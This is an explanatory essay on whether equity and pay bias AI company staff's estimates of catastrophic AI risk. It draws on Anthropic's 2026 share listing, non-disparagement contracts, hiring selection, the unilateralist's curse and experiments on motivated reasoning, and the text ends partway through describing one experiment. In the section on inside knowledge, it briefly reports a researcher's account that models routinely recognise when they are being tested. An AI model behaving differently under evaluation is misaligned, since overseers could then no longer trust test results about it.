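# Financial stakes and forecasts of AI risk: how far to discount people who are paid by the outcome

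## The argument and the money behind it

Forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the world come largely from the people who build it. They see new systems first and know best how those systems work. Many of them also own shares in the companies that sell the systems. This gives them a conflict of interest, because they owe the public an honest judgement but can gain or lose money depending on the judgement they give. Their judgement may still be right, but the conflict raises the question of how far to trust it, and people on both sides of the debate over AI's dangers have put that question to their opponents.

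The usual wording comes from the American novelist Upton Sinclair. Looking back in 1935 on his failed campaign for governor of California, Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Applied to AI, the thought is that an engineer with millions of dollars in company shares will find it hard to see that the company's product could end in catastrophe. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

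1. The people building AI hold large stakes in its going ahead.
2. Large stakes distort sincere judgement.
3. In AI, the distortion runs towards low estimates of risk.
4. Those who warn of the risk have no comparable stake.
5. So optimists' estimates of the risk deserve less weight.

Here, an optimist is someone who gives a low estimate of catastrophic risk from AI, and a pessimist is someone who gives a high one. The terms don't refer to how capable a person expects AI to become, and many pessimists expect it to become more capable than optimists do.

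Sinclair's man fails to understand rather than lies, and the argument about AI likewise concerns sincere belief. Psychologists call sincere reasoning "motivated" when it is biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants, usually without the reasoner noticing. Motivated reasoning is one of several ways pay and opinion can become linked.

The argument as people usually put it has a gap, because it starts with people who hold stakes and ends with optimists, who are a different group. A professor who owns no AI shares and thinks the danger negligible is an optimist, but the first four steps give no reason to discount that professor's view. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, owns a stake worth some $20 billion or more, but he is not an optimist, having put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. At best, the argument justifies giving less weight to estimates from optimists who also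 have money in AI.

Versions of this argument have appeared in print for some years. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda on motivated reasoning. They also write that some operators who might deliberately release an AI system that protects its own existence "might not understand the magnitude of the risk", and that others might decide the economic gain is worth it. This last failing differs from motivated reasoning, because an operator who accepts the risk for the gain may have forecast it accurately, and discounting that forecast would be a mistake.

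Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built something close to the second step into its own governance. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect most of the company's board. Keeping trustees free of shares would make little sense unless shares affected judgement, or at least outsiders' confidence in it.

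Critics also make this argument against pessimists, pointing to grants, book sales and the publicity value of fear instead of shares. When Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, many people saw this as "fear marketing" ahead of the company's share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

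### Paid by the outcome, or paid for accuracy

Almost everyone who forecasts AI professionally is paid by somebody, so the concern is what their pay depends on. Shareholders are paid by the outcome because they gain when companies build and sell AI, whether or not their own claims about it were true. Forecasters in scored tournaments, by contrast, are paid for accuracy.

Under the Brier score, a standard scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports a probability p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 20% and reports 5% adds 0.0225 to their expected penalty.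 A shareholder who believes 20% and says 5% faces no such penalty, and may profit if regulators and customers find the 5% reassuring.

It might seem that markets discipline shareholders in their own way, since anyone who holds a share too long loses money. But that discipline covers beliefs about revenue. It does not cover extinction, because in a world where everybody has died, a portfolio full of AI shares and a portfolio with none are worth the same. (Scored forecasters have this trouble too. Nobody will be around to collect.)

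### Four forecasts, not one

AI forecasts cover at least four questions: how capable AI will become, how soon, how much good it will do and how much harm. A financial stake may bias the answer to each differently. A shareholder has reason to hope that AI soon becomes very capable and does a great deal of good, because customers and investors pay for that. The shareholder would also like the harm to be small, but a more capable system can do more damage, so wishful thinking about capability may raise their estimate of harm.

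Most public argument about harm concerns p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Axios lists several estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% has a ten-year deadline that the others lack, so the four figures are not all estimates of the same thing. Axios adds that inside an AI company a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the same evidence could support a rather different number, and what people want to be true can influence their estimate more than it could influence, say, a forecast of next month's sales.

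A p(doom) also combines several of the forecasts. It is roughly the probability that AI becomes extremely capable, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it does. Suppose an engineer with no money at stake would put the first at 50% and the second at 20%, for a p(doom) of 10%. If the engineer owned shares, enthusiasm for the product might raise the first figure to 80%, and a wish to think well of it might lower the second to 12.5%. The p(doom) would still be 10%, so comparing it with an outsider's would not reveal that money had biased both estimates.

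### How large the stakes are

The first step of the argument is the easiest to check, and it became much easier when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Another $26 billion of shares went to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, so much of the industry that supplies AI companies with chips and computing now has a direct stake in Anthropic.

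Employees of such companies receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains only the difference between that price and the market price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share later. Both usually vest, or become the employee's to keep, on a schedule, and an employee who leaves early forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

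Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are a well-documented example. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each now earns a salary of $1.4 million. In 2026 each also received options and stock units that would be worth about $505 million, about 360 times that salary, if the company were worth $2 trillion. The stock units pay out quarterly over several years, provided the Amodeis are still at the company. Sinclair wrote about salary, but people paid this way have more at stake in their equity.

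The founders' stakes are extreme, but employees far below them also have large sums at stake. Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies these by the $83 offer price and divides by about 5,300 employees, which gives a mean of $43.9 million each. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the company's staff costs at $107,000 per worker per month, so the mean holding equals about 34 years of those costs.

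The $43.9 million is a gross figure, because holders of options still have to pay the fixed price before they own the shares. It is also a mean, which a few very large holdings pull upwards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. The typical employee therefore probably has much less than the average, though even a tenth of the average would be over $4 million.

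Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Four sessions after the listing, they were below the offer price, according to *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026). By 3 December they had reached $122.14 and the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (ABC Bourse, 2026). Some published valuations are much lower. *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026) gives $905 billion at a price of about $117, which implies fewer than 8 billion shares, while the trillion-dollar figures imply about 18 billion. The difference comes from which shares are counted, and it doesn't change what any one holder owns.

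The table values the same holdings at each of these prices. The staff columns use the share counts in the prospectus. The last column assumes a stake of 240 million shares, roughly what each of the seven co-founders owns according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All the holdings are gross.

| Share price | Company value | All staff options and stock units | Mean per employee | One co-founder |
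|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | $232 billion | $44 million | $19.9 billion |
| $97.17 (first close, 19 November) | $1.76 trillion | $272 billion | $51 million | $23.3 billion |
| $122.14 (3 December) | $2.2 trillion | $342 billion | $65 million | $29.3 billion |
| $61.07 (half the 3 December price) | $1.1 trillion | $171 billion | $32 million | $14.7 billion |

Each $1 rise in the share price is worth about $528,000 to the mean employee. Options gain proportionally more than shares. Someone with an option to buy at $50 (an invented figure) would have made $33 a share at the offer price and $72 on 3 December, so their gain would have more than doubled while the share price rose 47%.

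The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. Staff cannot quickly remove their conflict of interest by selling their shares, either. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell only a tenth of their shares on the day of the listing and cannot sell a further 35% until the company has published its results for 2026. They must wait longer to sell the rest, which is more than half of their shares.

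OpenAI has not yet gone public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less keen than it had hoped. People who hold equity in OpenAI are therefore waiting for a sale whose price depends on how investors feel about AI over the next few months, which gives them a financial reason not to conclude that the product is too dangerous to build.

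### What a pause would cost

Some pessimists want companies to stop developing more powerful AI until someone can show that it is safe. Acting on that view would cost shareholders money, and how much would depend on which companies stopped.

If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would carry on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company concedes it will lose to its rivals without such AI. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. The share sales added a little under $118 billion before fees. Anthropic would still have to meet those commitments if it gave up its growth.

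Any estimate of how far the shares would fall is a guess. The last row of the table assumes that the price halves, in which case the mean employee would lose about $32 million on paper and each co-founder nearly $15 billion. That assumption isn't extreme, since it would return the price to roughly where it stood in the spring, when private investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share.

A pause that bound every company would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders less than a pause by Anthropic alone. Under an industry-wide pause, the company could keep selling its existing models and spend less on training new ones, and no competitor would overtake it. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to prefer that kind of pause. This matches the company's position as Mowshowitz reads it, which is that Anthropic will slow down if the whole industry does, but not by itself. People who own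 no shares also hold this view, because they think a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Knowing who owns shares is not enough to judge whether they are right.

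## Why pay and opinion can go together

Suppose that engineers at AI companies give lower estimates of catastrophic risk than equally expert people elsewhere. There are at least six possible explanations for such a gap. One is that owning shares has distorted the engineers' judgement, but in most of the others money hasn't changed anybody's mind.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a journalist, "I think the risk is about 2%", while outside experts put it at about 10%. For each explanation, the table shows what could have led the engineer to say 2%, and how far to trust that figure if the explanation is correct.

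| Explanation | How the engineer comes to say 2% | Is the engineer honest? | How far to trust the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Believes 10%, but fears losing the job | No | Hardly at all |
| Motivated reasoning | Believed 10% on joining, then kept finding reasons to lower it | Yes | Less than a disinterested expert's 2%, unless the reasons hold up |
| Selection | Believed 2% before applying, and took the job because of it | Yes | As much as any expert's 2%, but agreement from other insiders adds little |
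| Moral hazard | Believes 2% on good evidence, and builds anyway because others bear most of the loss | Yes | Fully, but not the engineer's advice to go ahead |
| Colleagues' influence | Believed 10% on joining, then came round to what everyone at work thinks | Yes | As one shared opinion, however many colleagues repeat it |
| Inside knowledge | Has seen test results that outsiders haven't | Yes | More than an outsider's 10% |

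The engineer lies in only one of these cases, so people can doubt the estimate without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

### Misreporting and silence

Employees can mislead the public without saying anything false. Suppose four engineers privately put the risk at 2%, 2%, 10% and 30%, an average of 11%. If the last two keep quiet, the public hears from two sincere engineers who both say 2%.

Contracts have given AI staff reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity potentially worth millions of dollars, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many Google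 DeepMind employees signed a promise not to disparage the company as a condition of getting the job. One of them thought the promise was meant to intimidate people even if Google could never enforce it.

Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers want it to change the older agreements too. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) credits the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori with helping to force the change for former staff. Liguori's complaint was about Google's work for Israel, so these contracts silence people on more than catastrophic risk.

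*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog, reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting. If those percentages refer only to the people who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had done so partly to protect their equity.

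The survey is some evidence that AI workers keep quiet to protect their equity, but it can't show how common this is. Mousicos gives no sample size or funder and doesn't explain how the agency found its respondents, so the 82% could describe a small or unusual group. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who didn't object to an exaggerated product demonstration would count. AIWI has set up an anonymous survey of AI company insiders, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board, that may give a better idea of how common this silence is.

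A study from another industry suggests that even a confidential survey can miss what staff think. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), by Thilo Tamme, Andrej Levin and others, describes how employees at a management consulting firm filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. That is only 9 to 18 people, and none of them was rating the risk of extinction. But an engineer who gives a low estimate of that risk on a questionnaire could also have worries that would come out in a longer conversation.

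Many AI staff do speak publicly about risk, though. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and publicly warned about extinction, two colleagues who were staying, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his warning. If staff gave low estimates mainly because they were misreporting their views, those estimates should rise when they can answer anonymously.

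### Motivated reasoning

An engineer who has reasoned towards a convenient answer will give the same 2% in private as in public. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting the right answer (an accuracy goal) from wanting a particular answer (a directional goal). People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and may combine these into new arguments. Because they don't notice that the search is one-sided, they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

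Kunda gives the example of a student who wants to believe in their academic future and so recalls more past successes than failures. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company might similarly remember the safety tests a model passed more readily than the ones it failed.

This effect has limits. In Kunda's account, people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", because they need a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. What they can justify depends on the evidence. An engineer who wants to believe a model is good at arithmetic has to give up that belief when the model gets the sums wrong. Nobody can run a comparable test for extinction, so wishes can influence a p(doom) much more. But a motivated estimate still comes with reasons, which other people can check without knowing anything about the engineer's finances.

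Wanting to be accurate helps, within limits. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less of several common biases. In some of them, this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence. Someone who has worked at an AI company for five years took in most of the evidence long before anyone asked for an estimate of risk, so asking them to justify it may do little to reduce bias. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help when people have no better method to use, and there is no established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

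Motivated reasoning is hard to demonstrate. In the 1970s, critics objected that people in every experiment then offered as proof of it could have reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. The engineer's 2% is ambiguous in the same way, since someone who always thought AI would be manageable would give a low number with or without shares. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who gains from which answer, but companies don't grant equity at random.

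### Selection

Suppose ten experts study the evidence and estimate the risk at 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40%. None has money at stake or a bias in either direction. An AI company offers all ten a job, and only those with estimates below 10% accept. The five who join average (1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 8) / 5 = 3.8%, and the five who decline average (10 + 15 + 20 + 30 + 40) / 5 = 23%. The outsiders' average is about six times the insiders', though nobody has changed their estimate.

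The job offers took the low estimates out of the outside group just as they kept the high ones out of the company. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the shares for the gap between the two averages, or to listen only to the outsiders. The average of all ten estimates is 13.4%, and calculating it requires both groups. One insider's estimate of 2% is as informative as it was before the job offer. But the fact that all five insiders put the risk below 10% is no further evidence about the risk, since they wouldn't be insiders otherwise.

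A resignation can lower both averages. If the expert who estimated 8% leaves the company, the insiders' average falls from 3.8% to 2.75%, and the outsiders' average falls from 23% to 20.5%. Anyone tracking the two averages would think that experts were becoming less worried, even though no one had changed their estimate.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a blog post about AI companies, applies this to hiring. Its example is a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company hires only people who underestimate the risk of destroying the world, all its staff may sincerely support taking that risk, without anyone having planned this. In a comment on the post, an OpenAI employee writing as leogao called selective hiring "very real". The commenter wrote that people who worry about extinction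 refuse to join OpenAI, that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress, and, as a guess, that the great majority of OpenAI's staff do not take the risk of extinction seriously. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, gave a similar account of its staff.

Vesting can slow this sorting, because an employee who grows worried has a reason to stay until their equity vests. Coxon, however, left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The article adds that others who resigned over safety had presumably kept their equity.

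Selection can also favour people who worry about AI risk. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, which probably attracts people who share the concern. Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If some companies attract optimists and others pessimists, a survey of the whole industry could find that its staff hold much the same views as outsiders, even though opinion strongly affected who joined each company.

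### When one person can go ahead alone

Selection matters more when one person's decision can affect everybody. Suppose each of the ten experts would build an AI system only if they thought the risk was below 1.5%. Nine would refuse, but if any one of the ten can build it alone, the expert who estimated 1% will go ahead and expose the other nine to the risk too.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project becomes more likely to go ahead as more people are able to start it on their own. In the model, N people who all want what is best for everyone each estimate the project's value. Their estimates are unbiased but include random errors, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the project is harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it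 as good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%, so the probability that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

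The curse applies to estimates of a project's overall value, so the people who start AI companies don't necessarily have a low p(doom). Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and went ahead. Coxon said the theory at Anthropic was that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Another commenter on *Irresponsible Companies* was worried that people at so many AI companies believe this of their own employer. They can't all be right, and the curse would produce this pattern, because the people most likely to found or join an AI company are those who most overestimate the good it will do.

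Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to suppose that their own estimate is the highest and to lower it accordingly. In one version of their model, the best rule for four people is to act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) replies that treaties, regulators and markets often deal with the problem without anyone adjusting their beliefs. Drug researchers, for instance, can safely pursue a doubtful molecule because later trials will catch most dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their advice. The curse also works in reverse when any one person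 can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking more risk than is good for everyone because others bear most of the loss. It can explain why someone with an accurate and alarming estimate of the risk keeps building AI. By itself, it can't explain why insiders' estimates would be lower than outsiders', because it doesn't lower anyone's estimate.

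Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and correctly believes that the company's project has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the employee could stop the project, but doing so would make the shares worthless, going ahead would be worth 95% of $10 million, or $9.5 million, on average. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a 5% risk to the employee's own life costs $500,000. The employee is therefore $9 million better off going ahead. For 340 million Americans, the same risk costs $170 trillion. The economist Charles Jones reasons similarly in *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk*, where the willingness to pay comes to $100,000 per person, the cost of a 1% risk of death at this rate.

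But few employees can stop a project. The last column of the table is for an employee who can only stay or quit, who would forfeit the shares by quitting, and who would raise the chance of disaster by a thousandth of a percentage point by staying.

| | Employee can stop the project | Employee can only stay or quit |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of disaster | 5% | 0.001% |
| Expected value of the shares | +$9.5 million | +$9.5 million |
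| Danger to the employee's own life | −$500,000 | −$100 |
| Employee's total | +$9 million | about +$9.5 million |
| Danger to 340 million Americans | −$170 trillion | −$34 billion |

The social sum leaves out any benefits the AI would bring to other people, which might be very large. But those benefits wouldn't change the employee's total.

People often object that AI staff have no reason to gamble with extinction because they would die too. This does limit moral hazard. An employee who could stop the project and held less than about $526,000 in shares would lose by going ahead. An employee with $10 million in shares would stop it only if they valued avoiding the disaster at more than $190 million, as someone who loves their children or cares about strangers might well do. But an employee who can only stay or quit would have to value avoiding the disaster at $950 billion for quitting to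 make sense.

The reasoning is even weaker for an employee who expects a replacement to do the same work. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes this point, and leogao reports that people at OpenAI defend their work by saying that someone else would do it.

The prospect of being harmed in the disaster themselves does much less to limit employees' motivated reasoning. An employee who has come to believe that the risk is 0.1% sees little danger to weigh against the value of their shares. Fear of dying may even strengthen the bias by giving them another reason to want the risk to be small. High stakes can make people more careful, but mainly when a correct answer would be useful to them. An employee who can't change the outcome gains little from learning that the risk is higher than they thought.

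Companies face moral hazard too. A Lawfare article on liability points out that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and compares the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That is about seven times what Anthropic was worth on 3 December, and Anthropic's shareholders can't lose more than their shares. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), funded by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI users and the public to be most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments to be most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch as a form of moral hazard.

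### Colleagues' influence

People who work together hear the same arguments and admire the same senior researchers, so their estimates are likely to converge. Pay matters here only because it brings them into the same office. If this explanation is right, a contractor without equity should move towards the company's view about as far as a shareholder does, which is one way to distinguish it from motivated reasoning.

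Coxon gave Axios an example of a shared belief that can spread this way. He said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pressing ahead. If a company's most respected people are worried, their influence can also raise their colleagues' estimates of the risk.

When insiders' opinions converge, asking many of them adds less to what one of them can tell us. The average of many estimates tends towards the truth when their errors are independent, but colleagues share their errors. If the errors in each pair of estimates have a correlation of r, then n estimates are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. A hundred engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent experts, and even at 0.1 they are worth about nine.

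AI companies may not be this uniform. According to leogao, leaders find it very hard to make employees believe particular things, and OpenAI has grown so fast that groups of recruits from Google and Amazon have brought their old cultures with them. Organisations that work on AI safety may have a similar problem. *Research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence* asks junior staff at these organisations to take a survey on whether they hold back in front of famous colleagues, though the request isn't yet evidence that they do.

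### Inside knowledge

Another possible reason the engineer says 2% is that it is about right. Staff use new models before the public does and see results that their companies don't publish. If this access explains the gap, discounting insiders' forecasts would give too little weight to the best available evidence.

What insiders learn isn't always reassuring, however. Coxon told Axios that models which recognise when they are being tested, once science fiction, are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An outsider who hadn't heard this might well give a lower estimate of the risk than he would.

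An insider's knowledge can also be incomplete. *Irresponsible Companies* imagines a danger that someone could see only by knowing three facts, each of which a different team is working on. leogao doubts that secrecy between teams explains much at OpenAI, but adds that teams in big companies don't talk to each other much anyway. A p(doom) also depends partly on how governments and rival companies will behave, and an engineer may know no more about that than anyone else.

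If insiders' estimates of AI risk differ from outsiders' because insiders know more, showing outsiders what insiders have seen should bring the outsiders' estimates closer to the insiders'. Contracts that stop staff from describing their work make this harder to test. They hurt honest optimists as well as would-be whistleblowers, because an engineer with good evidence that the risk is only 2% can't share it.

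## Experiments on whether money changes belief

Experimenters can test the second step of the argument, that large stakes distort sincere judgement, by randomly assigning which answer each person gains from. The two groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so selection can't explain any later difference in their beliefs.

Studies without random assignment are still open to the objection from the 1970s that people may only be reasoning from what they already believed. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised it against research on political reasoning. In these studies, supporters of two parties read the same evidence, and each side finds fault with whatever contradicts its views. But even someone who cares only about accuracy should be suspicious of a surprising result.

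Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI system is dangerous. An engineer had put the chance that the system was dangerous at 2%, and a critic had put it at 20%. Both had put the chance that the laboratory was competent at 50%. A competent laboratory's report is always right, while an incompetent one reports danger half the time, whether or not the system is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the engineer should now put the chance that the laboratory is competent at 4%, and the critic should put it at 29%. The engineer will seem to be making excuses, though neither calculation involved wishful thinking.

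### Plaintiffs, defendants and lawyers

The best-known experiment used a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before they bargained over a settlement, both guessed what a real judge had awarded. Students earned $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the judge's award and $1 for every $10,000 won or saved in the settlement, according to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

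Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by more when the students had known their roles while reading. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), which reviews such experiments, lists a sample of 94 and an effect on the guesses of 0.93 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Pairs who had read the file first also settled more often, even though they knew their roles by the time they bargained. An estimate that someone forms before having a stake seems to stay somewhat neutral afterwards, so what an engineer thought about AI risk before joining a company may be especially informative.

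The effect was smaller when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. By Schwardmann and colleagues' figures, the guesses differed by only 0.39 standard deviations. Knowing one's role first still made settlement less likely, but the reduction was so much smaller that a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, which seems generous.

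Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students, again with a reward for accurate guesses. The judge had awarded only $30,560. Plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by an average of $4,676 among pairs who had first listed the weaknesses in their own case, and by $21,783 among the others. Only 4% of the pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

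The bias can appear without money. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students took part in a class argument of a real insider-trading case, randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or play a judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win in the Supreme Court. About 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the defendant's lawyers. The students earned nothing for winning the argument or predicting correctly. Reminding some of them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" before they made their predictions had no detectable effect.

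Most of these students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Those who had known it for five days showed about the same gap, so the bias appears quickly and may not grow much with time. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased. Such a result is a reason to doubt the average view of a group with a stake in the outcome, but it can't show that any particular member is biased.

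### Gaining from an answer without arguing for it

People who have a case to argue may remember best the points they plan to use. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, avoided this explanation by giving people a financial stake in an answer but no case to argue. 145 Oxford students looked at price charts and predicted the price of wheat at a later date. Some were "farmers", who earned up to £12 if the price was high, and the rest were "bakers", who earned up to £12 if it was low. Both groups could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

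Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did. That is less than 4% of the £12,000 range of possible prices, but a gap that large would be very unlikely if the roles made no difference (p = 0.0002). The figure excludes 13 students who admitted deliberately shading their predictions. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

Later work casts doubt on this result. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to reproduce it in 2022 and found a tendency towards pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found no sign that people revised their estimates of their chances of winning money in their own favour. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcome they want, but found no such bias when people state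 a probability. A p(doom) is a stated probability, so the second finding is more relevant to it than to a forecast of who will win an election.

Nearly all of these experiments offered people gains. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear has a stronger effect and tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. Participants saw one of two patterns on a screen and earned a bonus for correctly identifying it. One pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in most of the experiments, of losing money. Their answers could not prevent the shock or the loss, yet participants showed wishful thinking: they were less accurate when the threatening pattern appeared. When the researchers presented the money as a gain instead, the wishful thinking disappeared and participants showed some pessimism.

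This creates a problem for the argument about AI, because shares mainly offer a prospect of gain, while the frightening outcome is a catastrophe that threatens people who own no shares just as much. If fear drives wishful thinking, outsiders should underestimate the risk too, and comparing them with insiders won't reveal the error. The exception is an employee who already thinks of $10 million in unvested equity as their own. A pause in AI development would feel like a loss to them, so the experiments with losses would apply.

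### Pay or loyalty

The lawsuit experiments make it hard to tell whether people favour a side because they profit from it or because it is theirs. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, separated the two by varying the pay. They split 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same information about a company, and the buyer and seller then negotiated its price.

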